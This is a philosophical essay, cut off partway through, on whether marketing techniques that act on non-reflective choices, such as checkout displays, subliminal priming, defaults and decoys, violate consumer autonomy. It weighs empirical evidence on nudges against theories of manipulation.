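# Does influencing consumers' non-reflective choices violate their autonomy?

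## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Shops often sell things without giving customers a reason to buy them. They put chocolate beside the till, advertise perfume with a film star, label a yoghurt "95 per cent fat-free" instead of "5 per cent fat", and tick the insurance box in advance. These are non-reflective influences, which change a choice through fast or automatic mental processes rather than through the buyer's conscious weighing of reasons. Critics say that they violate the buyer's autonomy, which is roughly the ability to govern one's own choices by one's own values. Defenders reply that nudging someone towards a chocolate bar deprives them of nothing.

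In interviews for *Women's perceptions of factors influencing their food shopping choices*, one shopper described noticing sweets when a bit tired and thinking "I'll have a bar of chocolate before I get home for my tea". Nobody forced her or lied to her, but she had not planned to buy the bar, and shops know where tired people walk. Whether the choice was her own seems to depend on facts the story leaves out, such as whether she thought even briefly about whether she was hungry, whether she was glad of the comfort or had resolved that morning to give up sweets, whether she knew why the shop displays chocolate there, and how easily she could have walked past. Most women in the interviews described their shopping as conscious and planned, but for many of them awareness of their decisions came and went during a single trip, so one basket can hold both reflective and non-reflective choices.

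Supermarkets place food at checkouts as a strategy for encouraging impulse purchases, according to *The nature of UK supermarkets' policies on checkout food*, which reports that researchers considered around 80 per cent of UK checkout food unhealthy in 2014–15. The strategy appears to work, although its effect is hard to measure. *Supermarket policies on less-healthy food at checkouts* reports that when supermarkets adopted such policies, households immediately took home less of the food commonly sold at checkouts. The fall lasted twelve months in the main analysis but did not hold up when the researchers varied their assumptions. Shoppers also bought less of this food to eat on the go in supermarkets with such policies than in those without them. Because on-the-go purchases are more often impulsive, this suggests that checkout placement encourages impulse buying, but the two groups of supermarkets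 may also have differed in other ways.

### Personal autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as acting on considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and are not simply imposed from outside. Philosophers call this personal autonomy to distinguish it from Kant's moral autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. Someone can be personally autonomous in making a trivial or discreditable purchase.

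Autonomy also differs from freedom, which concerns what a person is able to do. Autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are independent and authentic. A supermarket that moves its chocolate to the till removes no options and raises no prices, so a shopper can still do everything she could before. Any complaint she has must be about how she came to want the chocolate or how that desire came to move her. Accounts of autonomy usually require some competence (rational thought, self-control, freedom from systematic self-deception) and some authenticity (the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them), and a sales technique might interfere with either. A display that tempts people when they are tired relies on a lapse of self-control. A campaign that links cigarettes with manliness could more plausibly be accused of giving people a desire that is not their own.

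Autonomy comes in degrees. A shopper who half notices the display and briefly considers buying the bar governs her choice more fully than one who finds it in her bag at home and cannot remember picking it up.

The word "autonomy" can also apply to a single choice or to a whole person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous people in general, though some cannot control their smoking. So a person can buy something unreflectively and still be autonomous overall. The unreflective purchase may even follow from an autonomous decision, as when a man decides to buy the same cereal every week so that he has more attention for other things. Conversely, many small influences, each harmless alone, might together leave a person with little say over how they spend their money.

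Autonomy can also be basic or ideal. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself, and any plausible account of it must include most adults. Ideal autonomy means being as authentic and as free of distorting influence as possible, and few people, if any, may ever reach it. Nearly everybody buys bread out of habit, so a test that every habitual purchase fails is a test of ideal autonomy, and failing it does not show that anyone has wronged the buyer.

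### Desires about desires

The modern discussion of autonomy began in the 1970s with the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. They distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting chocolate, from higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want chocolate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains their view that a decision deserves protection from interference when it is rooted in the person's values and commitments, and has a weaker claim to protection when it conflicts with them. In their model, a person acts autonomously when a second-order volition endorses the desire that moves them. To have such a volition is to want a desire to be the one that leads to action, rather than only to want to have it.

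Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's 1971 description, in which the addict can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", a being that has conflicting desires but no preference about which of them it acts on. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but later writers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

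The dieter at the till mildly resembles the unwilling addict. Another shopper may reach for the same bar with as little thought, but she likes being someone who allows herself a treat, and would say so if asked. Whether a choice fits what someone wants to want is therefore a separate question from how much they reflect before choosing. Endorsement may not be enough for autonomy either, since someone could have tampered with it. Dworkin's condition of procedural independence is meant to address this problem. It requires that a person's acceptance of their desires not itself result from influences that subvert reflection.

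### Choosing without much reflection

Writers on consumer behaviour often explain unplanned purchases with a two-process theory of the mind. *Can Healthy Checkout Counters Improve Food Purchases?*, which describes experiments in Dutch supermarkets, uses the familiar version, with a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. It adds that customers are mostly unaware of in-store influences, and cites an estimate that they make more than half of their in-store purchases impulsively. Psychologists dispute whether the mind divides into two such systems, and whether speed, automaticity and lack of awareness occur together as consistently as the theory implies. The question about autonomy arises either way, because it requires only that people make some choices with little reflection, and the interviews with shoppers are enough evidence that they do.

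A non-reflective choice is not always the result of a non-reflective influence. A man who buys his usual cereal each week chooses without reflection, though no seller is steering him at that moment. Conversely, a person may think hard about a purchase and still be swayed by the wording of the offer.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Most selling is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Rational persuasion is offering reasons or evidence for another person to assess, as when a shop assistant tells a customer that one kettle uses less electricity than another and shows the figures. Coercion changes the options a person has, typically by a threat. On one account, coercion requires incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

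People often call influence that falls between them manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the word covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten example tactics, including exaggerating the advantages of an option, inducing guilt, and nagging. Theories of manipulation tend to explain some of these better than others. Some theorists define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason (a phrase with several meanings), some as trickery, and some as pressure short of coercion. The display at the till involves no nagging and need not mislead anyone, so it is most likely to count as manipulation under the theories about bypassing reason.

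The entry warns against defining manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion. Anyone who accepts that definition and also holds that manipulation is always wrong has to conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anyone. Shopkeepers who play pleasant music or smile at customers would then be acting wrongly, as swindlers do, which few people would accept.

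### How the commercial dispute began

The modern debate about whether marketing undermines consumers' autonomy dates from the late 1950s. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), Vance Packard described how advertisers were hiring psychologists to find out what motivated people unconsciously, and he saw this as a retreat from the long struggle to become "a rational and self-guiding being". The book became a bestseller and, as Williams, Marks and Pick write in *How do advertisers get inside our heads?*, fed American fears of brainwashing and mind control. Schwarzkopf, in *Hidden Persuaders*, summarizes Packard's charge as being that advertisers undermined the rational autonomy of consumers and citizens. Packard was more careful than this reputation suggests, conceding that the persuaders were far from infallible and that most advertising people still did a straightforward job. He also ended with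 a slightly different complaint, that the manipulators invade the privacy of people's minds, including their privacy to be irrational.

A year later, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) made a broader claim in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. He argued that economists' defence of ever-greater production, that it satisfies people's wants, fails if production also creates those wants. Production can create wants passively, when people come to want what their neighbours buy, or actively, through advertising, whose main function, in Galbraith's view, is to create new desires. He held that urgent wants must be "original with" the person who has them, as when a hungry man needs no one to tell him that he needs food.

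Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in 1961, in an essay DiLorenzo reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). Hayek granted that people would not want most of the things they want if nobody supplied them, and thought that the innate wants were probably only food, shelter and sex. But he argued that this is true of literature too. He had acquired his own taste for Jane Austen from others, and schools try to produce such tastes in children, yet nobody concludes that the taste is worthless. He also argued that each producer's advertising is only one influence among many, that rivals pull the other way, and that consumers still choose among the products offered. No producer can therefore in any real sense "determine" what people want. Hayek allowed that if producers could, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity.

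Galbraith and Hayek were arguing about the value of production, but Hayek's point that a want can come from other people and still be one's own also applies to autonomy. If an outside origin disqualified a desire, hardly any desire would qualify. Hayek's point about determination applies less well. A display that sways one tired shopper in twenty doesn't determine anyone's wants in his sense, but it may still make that shopper's choice less self-governed. A shopper can also pick up a chocolate bar without the kind of reading and judging through which a pupil acquires a taste for Austen.

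### The argument for "always"

Packard's worry about the self-guiding consumer can be turned into an argument that non-reflective selling always violates autonomy:

1. A choice is autonomous only if the chooser's own reasoning governs it.
2. Non-reflective influences change choices without passing through that reasoning.
3. A choice changed in this way is less autonomous.
4. Deliberately causing this violates the chooser's autonomy.

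Since sellers place, frame and pre-select on purpose, the conclusion would cover the chocolate at the till along with much of modern retailing.

Step 1 requires that reasoning govern the choice. On Frankfurt's rival model, a thoughtless choice can be autonomous if the person endorses the desire behind it. Asking whether the buyer endorses the desire therefore tests step 1.

Step 2 is partly a matter of fact. To show that a technique bypasses the buyer's reasoning, one has to find out how it works and then decide what counts as bypassing. A habit that the buyer formed for good reasons is hard to classify, because the buyer did reason, but at an earlier time.

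Several tests help determine whether the buyer loses autonomy in step 3. If the buyer accepts the desire, we need to ask whether they came to accept it independently and whether they would also accept how the desire came about. We also need to ask whether they could have noticed the influence and acted against it, because a person who can easily say no keeps some control even if they don't say no. Ease of resistance also matters in step 4, as do the seller's aims and the number of other influences on the same person.

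Because the conclusion includes the word "always", one technique to which any step of the argument doesn't apply is enough to refute it, even though many other techniques might still violate autonomy. The philosopher Robert Arrington went further in *Advertising and behavior control* (1982), concluding that advertising violates the consumer's autonomy neither intrinsically nor frequently. One clear exception would establish that the violation isn't intrinsic, but showing that it isn't frequent requires evidence about what advertisers actually do and how well it works.

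### Diminished, violated, wrong

People on both sides of the dispute tend to conflate three claims: that an influence diminishes autonomy, that it violates autonomy, and that using it is wrong all things considered.

To diminish autonomy is to make a choice less self-governed, which can happen without anyone being at fault. Tiredness diminishes autonomy, and so can a shelf that a shop assistant stacked without considering its effect on customers. An agent violates a person's autonomy only by diminishing it in a way that wrongs them, which requires that the agent had some duty not to do so. Steps 1 to 3 of the argument, if they are sound, show only that non-reflective influence diminishes autonomy. The accusation of violation therefore depends on step 4, which is not obvious. A friend who puts a cake in front of a dieting guest has deliberately made the guest more likely to give in to temptation,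 yet most people would call this thoughtless at worst.

An act that violates someone's autonomy may still be justified all things considered. Suppose a surgeon tells a frightened patient that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate and doesn't mention the equivalent 10 per cent death rate, because the patient will probably die without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think steering people in such ways can be justified even when it is manipulative. A seller trying to meet a quarterly target would have more trouble finding as strong a justification. An act can also be wrong without violating autonomy. It would be wrong for a shop to sell a solvent to a buyer who has explained, calmly and after long thought, that he means to poison his neighbour's dog, even though the sale would fully respect the buyer's autonomy.

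## Finding out how the influence works

The argument that influencing non-reflective choices always violates autonomy groups together methods that have little in common except that none of them gives the buyer a reason. A brand name flashed too fast to read, a pre-ticked insurance box and an often-repeated jingle work through different mental processes, and the evidence that they change what people buy ranges from strong to almost non-existent.

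The first question is whether the seller is influencing anyone at all. Ivanković and Engelen (2023), in *Market nudges and autonomy*, mention a gym that signed up 6,000 long-term subscribers with room for only 300 to exercise, because it correctly expected that many would hardly ever come. The gym profited from a mistake it had not caused. Ivanković and Engelen disapprove, but they distinguish such cases from market nudges, in which a seller deliberately uses an automatic mental shortcut to steer a purchase without removing options or changing prices.

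### Subliminal exposure

A subliminal message is too brief or too faint for people to notice, although their senses register it. In theory, flashing the name of a drink brand makes the name easier to recall for a short time, so it comes to mind first when the viewer wants a drink.

James Vicary, an American market researcher, made subliminal advertising famous. On 12 September 1957 he told a press conference that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, for three milliseconds every five seconds during showings of the film *Picnic*. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 58 per cent and soft drink sales by 18 per cent over six weeks. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* recounts how Britain, Australia and the American broadcasters' association then banned subliminal advertising without waiting for evidence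 that it worked. Other researchers could not reproduce the result. Vicary had used no control group and had published nothing in a scientific journal, and after five years he admitted that the experiment was "a gimmick". He had made up the figures to revive his failing firm.

Far fewer people heard the admission than the announcement. Even *Subliminal Priming*, a scholarly review from 2018, presents Vicary's sales increases as real and adds that a later study verified them.

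That later study, by Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus (2006), is the best-known evidence that subliminal advertising can work at all. The volunteers did an attention task on a computer. For half of them, the words "Lipton Ice" flashed up repeatedly for 23 milliseconds at a time, while the other half got a nonsense string. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice, a brand of iced tea, and mineral water. The experimenters had picked the brand because people thought it quenched thirst but seldom named it as their favourite. Those who had been exposed to the name chose the tea more often, but only if they were thirsty. In a second experiment the researchers gave half the volunteers salt drops to make them thirsty, with these results:

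| Share choosing Lipton Ice | Brand name flashed | Nonsense flashed |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | more than 80% | 30% |
| Not thirsty | about 50% | 20% |

The gap is about 50 percentage points among thirsty people and about 30 among the rest. At face value, these figures suggest that thirst strengthened the effect but was not necessary for it, although the 30-point gap may be due to chance.

Later experiments narrowed the claim. In 2011 members of the same team found an effect only in thirsty people who liked the tea but did not drink it regularly, and none in people whose favourite drink it already was. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, ran an online version with 140 American adults, who rated how likely they would be to order a Red Bull if they had to stay up late. People exposed to the name averaged 3.41 on a seven-point scale, against 2.57 for the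 control group. The difference came from people who like risk and novelty, and the study measured stated intentions rather than purchases. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, got thirsty people to choose the flashed brand in a simulated shop, but the effect disappeared when the choice came fifteen minutes after the flash.

Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* is the most direct challenge. A first experiment with 230 people gave some hints of an effect. Huestegge then tested 146 more people, all in the high-thirst condition where the effect should have been strongest, and found none. An older meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), which Bustin and colleagues cite, found an average correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal messages and people's choices, which accounts for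 less than half of one per cent of the variation in those choices. If subliminal advertising works at all, its effect is probably much narrower than Vicary's audience feared, limited to people who are thirsty, already like the drink and are about to buy one.

### Association

Advertisers usually do it openly when they associate a product with something pleasant. If a perfume appears beside a film star often enough, some of the viewer's feeling about the star transfers to the perfume. The viewer sees the advertisement but may not notice the transfer.

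The Lipton researchers tested a hidden form of this. They flashed the brand name during a funny scene from the cartoon *Madagascar* and during a disturbing one from *Trainspotting*, a film about heroin addicts. Compared with a control group, thirsty viewers chose the tea more often after the cartoon and less often after *Trainspotting*. Shops use music in a similar way. Scientific American describes an experiment in a British supermarket that stocked French and German wines at equal prices. The shop played French accordion music on some days and German brass bands on others. Customers bought relatively more of the wine that matched the music, and very few could say afterwards whether they had heard any. In an American wine shop, customers bought more expensive bottles, but not more of them, when classical music was playing than when pop was.

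These experiments resemble a larger body of work on priming, the idea that a passing word, image or sound can set off related behaviour. Many of the best-known priming findings failed to replicate when other psychologists repeated the experiments with more people. *Priming Automatic Behaviors* (2026), from Replicability-Index, a blog that checks the credibility of psychological research, concludes that nobody has reliably shown that such unnoticed cues meaningfully change everyday behaviour. Some researchers defend a narrower version of the idea. *In Visceral Control* (2025) reports that cues can still sway choices related to a person's current bodily state, as when the colour orange affects which foods hungry people pick. The wine results may be sound, but they are weak evidence that a shop can use music to get customers to buy whatever it chooses.

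What a film star adds to sales is harder to isolate, because the same advertisement also tells people that the perfume exists.

### Placement and salience

A seller can also change what customers notice, or how far they have to walk or reach. Supermarkets put milk and eggs at the back so that people who came for them pass other products on the way. A car dealer talks about the monthly payment and steers the conversation away from the number of months. People choose among the things that have caught their attention, and small amounts of effort put them off.

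The results depend heavily on the details. *Meaningless Means #1* (Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, 2022) describes a study in which canteens in four countries labelled the vegetarian option "dish of the day". Overall, 15.5 per cent of students chose it with the label and 12.7 per cent without. In Denmark, a smaller share chose it with the label (4 of 37) than without (7 of 47). The study did not assign individual students at random, so even the small overall rise may have another cause. In a different experiment, participants imagined dinner with a friend and picked from a menu. They chose vegetarian food less often when the menu listed it in its own section, perhaps because non-vegetarians took the heading to mean that they could skip it.

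Physical changes have better support than labels and background cues. Replicability-Index harshly criticises priming but accepts that portion size, convenience and the availability of food reliably affect behaviour. The checkout display is a physical change of this kind, since it puts chocolate within reach of people standing still. It remains uncertain how many extra bars a given display sells, as the mixed results on supermarket policies suggest.

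### Defaults

A default is what the customer gets by doing nothing, such as travel insurance when the box is already ticked. It can influence her choice in at least three ways. She may keep the insurance because unticking the box takes effort, or because she already thinks of it as hers and dislikes giving it up. She may also take the tick as a recommendation, which gives her a reason of sorts to keep it, though possibly a bad one.

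Defaults have some of the strongest evidence of any technique here. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, published in Behavioral Scientist, reports an average effect of *d* = 0.68 across 58 pooled studies with nearly 74,000 participants. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.68 means that about 75 per cent of the people who faced the default would score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the default had no effect.

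The effects vary widely around the average. Several of the studies found no significant effect and two found that the default backfired. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) contrasts this spread with earlier descriptions of default effects as "law-like". In restaurants and canteens, though, defaults seem to work much better than other nudges. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarizes a study of 78 attempts to steer diners. Twelve changed the default, and that was the only kind of nudge that worked.

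### Anchors and decoys

An anchor is a number that pulls later judgements towards itself. A seller who opens at £9,000 for a used car makes £7,500 look like a concession and keeps the haggling closer to the opening price than it would otherwise be. Psychologists have reproduced anchoring many times, mostly by having people estimate an unfamiliar quantity after seeing a high or a low number. It is less clear how far an anchor moves a price when the buyer can look up what other dealers charge.

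A decoy is an option that is plainly worse than one of the others and so makes that one look good by comparison. Hardly anyone is supposed to choose the decoy itself. The standard example, which Ivanković and Engelen take from the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, is a subscription offer from *The Economist* with the web edition for $59, the print edition for $125, or both for $125. The print-only option is the decoy, since the bundle adds the web edition at the same price. When Ariely showed students all three options, 84 out of 100 chose the bundle and 16 chose web only. When he removed the print-only option, 32 out of 100 chose the bundle and 68 chose web only.

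These figures allow a short calculation. Suppose the two groups were alike, so that each shows what the other would have done under the other offer. Call the number of students in 100 who take the bundle only if the decoy is there *b*, and the number who take it only if the decoy is absent *c*. The difference between the groups gives

*b* − *c* = 84 − 32 = 52.

If the decoy put nobody off the bundle, *c* is zero and the decoy changed 52 choices in 100. For every student it put off, it must have attracted one more, so 52 is the minimum. Only 16 students rejected the bundle when the decoy was there, so *c* is at most 16 and *b* is at most 68. The decoy therefore changed between 52 and 84 choices in 100. With only a hundred students in each group, the figure of 52 also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

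That is a large effect, but the data don't show which students it influenced or what any of them were thinking. Between 16 and 32 of the 84 who chose the bundle would have chosen it anyway. Among the rest, one student may have grabbed an apparent bargain. Another may have wondered for the first time what a printed copy was worth to her and decided that she would enjoy reading it on the train. Both count as changed choices, but only the first looks like a loss of autonomy, and even that student might be quite happy with how she chose.

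Attempts to reproduce decoy effects have had mixed results. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effects when numbers described the options, but mostly not when people saw pictures of the products or tried them. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported the same year that most of their attempts had also failed. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who first described the effect in 1982, replied that a decoy works only on people who notice that it is inferior and don't already have a firm preference. *The Economist*'s offer, with its two identical prices, suits a decoy unusually well. A decoy would probably be much less likely to sway a shopper comparing two jackets on a rail.

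### Repetition

Repetition makes a brand familiar, and people tend to like familiar things slightly more and to find familiar claims easier to believe. A shopper facing six unknown washing powders and one she has heard of may choose the one she knows without recalling any advertisement for it. Laboratory studies since the 1960s support the link between exposure and liking, although the liking can level off or turn into irritation.

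In the market, additional advertising usually has a small effect. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) estimated how television advertising affected the sales of 288 brands, and found that for more than 80 per cent of them a little extra advertising would have cost more than it earned. People mostly knew these brands already, and decades of repeated advertising may have done a great deal to make them known, but that effect is much harder to measure.

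### How strong are nudges on average?

Since many of these techniques count as nudges, it is tempting to look up how well nudges work in general. Mertens and colleagues (2022) did the most cited calculation, pooling 447 effects from 212 publications into an average of *d* = 0.43. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish an experiment that worked than one that didn't, and this publication bias inflates any average of published results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several ways of correcting for it:

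| Kind of nudge | Average *d* before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Changing the structure of the choice | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assisting people, for instance with reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All nudges about food | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| All nudges about finance | 0.23 | 0.00 |

For informational nudges, the corrected data are strong evidence against an average effect. For nudges overall, and for structural nudges, which include defaults, the data are inconclusive about whether there is an effect, although the paper's title is easy to misread as saying that nudges don't work. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, they found weak evidence for a small overall effect of 0.11. They also found real variation between studies almost everywhere, so some nudges may work well even where the average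 is zero.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who write the research-methods blog Data Colada, think that both averages are meaningless. The largest food effect in the data, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when it served 50% more for the same price. They argue that averaging this effect with that of the vegetarian menu produces a number that describes neither. Barbara Rolls, a researcher on the pasta study, told them that it had not involved nudging.

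Replicability-Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the correction methods for assuming that true effects follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire and, since about 91 per cent of the published effects were positive, that most of those failures went unpublished. That may be right, but the same data would also appear if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot, and the methods cannot distinguish between the two situations. Using a method that looks only at the positive results, the blog estimates their average true effect at 0.37, with a wide margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60.

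Newer work has not settled the matter. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarizes an analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses. After correction, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero, and the analysis could not identify the conditions under which nudges succeed. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, examined 144 estimates and found strong evidence that attempts to make people behave in greener ways without paying them had an average effect of zero. For the 11 estimates they classed as nudges, the corrected average was 0.17 in the intended direction, but there was too little evidence to tell whether that effect was real.

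One way to avoid publication bias is to use trials that were recorded whether or not they succeeded. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. In 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The journal average is also raised by one unusual study, in which telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same apparently tripled the organic share. Data Colada calculates that the average falls to 6.4 points without that paper.

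The average from the nudge-unit trials is the most trustworthy of these, but it comes from government agencies that weren't selling products, so it is a poor guide to how a ticked box affects insurance sales. Even though the nudge left nearly everyone's behaviour unchanged, an extra 1.4 customers in every 100 could be worth a lot of money to a supermarket chain.

### From influence to control

The public of 1957 inferred control from reputation. People who reason that firms would not spend so much on advertising unless it worked make a milder version of the same inference. Ivanković and Engelen come close to it when they suggest that marketers' methods may often be more effective than those of behavioural scientists, even where nobody knows whether the marketers tested them in controlled experiments. Long experience may well have taught sellers what works, but it may also have led them to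 credit whatever they were doing when sales went up, whether or not it caused the increase.

Barbara Phillips argued the opposite in *In Defense of Advertising* (1997). Critics blame advertising for making people value consumption above other things, use goods to meet social needs and feel dissatisfied with what they have. Phillips argued that these critics overrate advertising's power, and that the trends stem from capitalism, of which advertising is only the most visible part. The modest returns on television advertising fit that view. But Phillips was defending advertising against the charge that it reshapes society, and, as in the reply to Hayek, a weak influence can still sway an individual shopper. Her argument also has little bearing on defaults, which can work without persuading anyone.

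People can make a similar mistake when they draw conclusions about individuals from averages. Suppose a shop moves its chocolate to the till, and the share of customers who buy some rises from 5 to 8 in 100. If the customers are otherwise alike, the display led at least three in every 100 to buy chocolate when they otherwise wouldn't have, and the shop has good reason to keep it there. But 92 in 100 still bought none, and up to five of the eight who did would have bought it from the old shelf.

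## Testing whether the influence bypasses reason

According to step 2 of the argument for "always", non-reflective influences change choices without passing through the chooser's reasoning. Sales figures alone don't show whether this is true. Suppose a shop's display sells three extra chocolate bars per hundred customers. One of those three customers may have picked up a bar while reading a message on his phone, and step 2 sounds right about him. But another may have seen the chocolate and remembered that she had missed lunch, which makes it doubtful that the display bypassed her reasoning.

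Philosophers usually say that such influences "bypass" reason. They have mostly defined this term while trying to define manipulation, which is a slightly different project from deciding when someone loses autonomy. Their definitions are still the best candidates for what step 2 could mean.

### Three meanings of "bypass"

In the strictest sense, an influence bypasses reason when it produces behaviour without any deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising as the public imagined it after Vicary's announcement, in which a flashed "Drink Coke" sends people to the foyer as automatically as a tap below the knee makes the leg kick. Hypnosis and conditioning, as exaggerated in films, would also qualify. An appeal to a motive the buyer is unaware of might qualify too. The philosopher Eric Cave treats such appeals as manipulation, and Packard accused advertisers of roughly this practice.

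In a looser sense, an influence bypasses reason if the buyer is unaware of it, even if she deliberates carefully about her choice. The customers who bought French wine while accordion music played could presumably have given reasons for their choice, but the music would not have been one of them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence of roughly this kind, though a hidden influence is not necessarily hard to resist.

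In the loosest sense, an influence bypasses reason when it adds a non-rational factor to deliberation. The buyer deliberates and may notice exactly what the seller is doing, but something that isn't a reason decides the outcome. For example, a handsome face on a perfume advertisement can decide a purchase even though it is no evidence about the perfume. Joseph Raz had something like this in mind when he wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

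### Too few cases or too many

The strict meaning of "bypassing reason" gives a clear test, but almost no real selling meets it. Even the Lipton Ice experiment probably doesn't, because the volunteers' own thirst and tastes still helped determine what they drank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar conclusion about everyday manipulation, because people still deliberate when they are guilt-tripped, flattered or nagged.

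The closest thing to an exception in ordinary commerce is a pre-ticked box that the customer doesn't notice. A man who books a flight and clicks "pay" without seeing the box buys insurance without deliberating about it. But he never made a choice about insurance, so it is odd to say that the airline changed his choice. His complaint is more like that of a diner billed for a dish he didn't order.

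If we loosen the meaning to cover any non-rational factor, it includes far too much. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview. Both are attempts to get better treatment by means other than argument. A good suit is poor evidence of how a person will work day to day, yet we normally call wearing one "dressing appropriately" and would think less of a candidate who refused to do it on principle.

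Cohen adds that the problem extends beyond manners, because people can hardly speak without influencing each other in this way. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on the speaker's tone. The tone is not an argument, and the hearer doesn't assess it as one. If tone of voice bypasses reason, so does nearly all conversation, including a shop assistant's explanation of a kettle's running costs.

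Someone who believes that non-reflective selling always violates autonomy could accept all this and reply that autonomy comes in degrees. Perhaps the smile does make the clerk's behaviour less self-governed, but by too little for anyone to mind. I think this reply is consistent, but it leaves the argument weak. If we bypass each other's reason all day without complaint, then a defender of step 4 has to explain why the shop wrongs its customers when the smiling customer doesn't wrong the clerk. The shop's wish for money can't be the whole explanation, because the interviewee wants money too.

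Another solution is to widen the idea of reason to include fitting emotions. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may give a smoker no new information, but fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, and the picture may help him appreciate the seriousness of a risk he already knew about. But we then need a way to distinguish emotional appeals that engage reason from those that don't, as the Stanford entry points out, and the notion of bypassing was meant to provide it.

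Defining bypassing by the buyer's lack of awareness wrongly excludes open pressure and wrongly includes harmless aids to understanding. A salesman who keeps a couple in a room for four hours, sighing whenever they mention leaving, openly pressures them, as does a child who nags for a telephone. Few readers notice that wide margins and clear type help them understand a contract, yet nobody would object to a bank using them. The definition also leaves unclear what the buyer has to be unaware of. Everyone can see the chocolate at the till, but fewer people notice that it is making them hungry, and fewer still think about why the shop put it there.

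### From bypassing reason to damaging it

Smiles and suits can influence people without harming their thinking, so many philosophers now ask whether an influence makes reasoning work badly, which this report calls subverting reason, rather than whether it bypasses reason. Cohen traces the pairing of the two ideas to Lawrence Stern, who described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities". Jason Hanna (2015) still required manipulation to use non-rational means, but added that these must make the target's deliberation worse, which excludes smiles, suits and clear type.

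"For the worse" requires a comparison, and the obvious one is with how the buyer would otherwise have decided. In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas distinguishes harnessing irrationality, which is working through an irrational process, from subverting rationality, which is making someone's decision-making less rational than it would have been. A seller can harness irrationality without subverting rationality. Suppose hurried shoppers always take whichever tin of tomatoes is at eye level, and the shop moves its own brand there. The shoppers leave with a different tin, but their decision-making is no less rational than it was before the move.

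Defenders of nudging often point out, correctly, that something has to be at eye level, but this excuses less than it seems to. The Stanford entry gives the example of a man on a packed underground train who knows that passengers will inevitably bump into one another, and uses the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. His bump isn't innocent just because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a shop that leaves its customers' reasoning no worse than before may still be open to criticism, though the criticism would have to be about something other than their reasoning.

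Moti Gorin moves further from the idea of bypassing. He holds that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and that it can leave the victim's reasoning unimpaired. In his best-known case, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques reflects, accepts them and kills himself, without James ever impairing his reasoning.

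Gorin's full definition covers anyone who deliberately influences another person, without coercion, in one of four ways. The influencer may believe that the other person lacks sufficient reason to act as he intends. He may believe the person has sufficient reason but not be moved by it himself. He may be moved by that reason but lead the person to act for a different one. Or he may use means that don't reliably track reasons, such as framing, defaults and background music.

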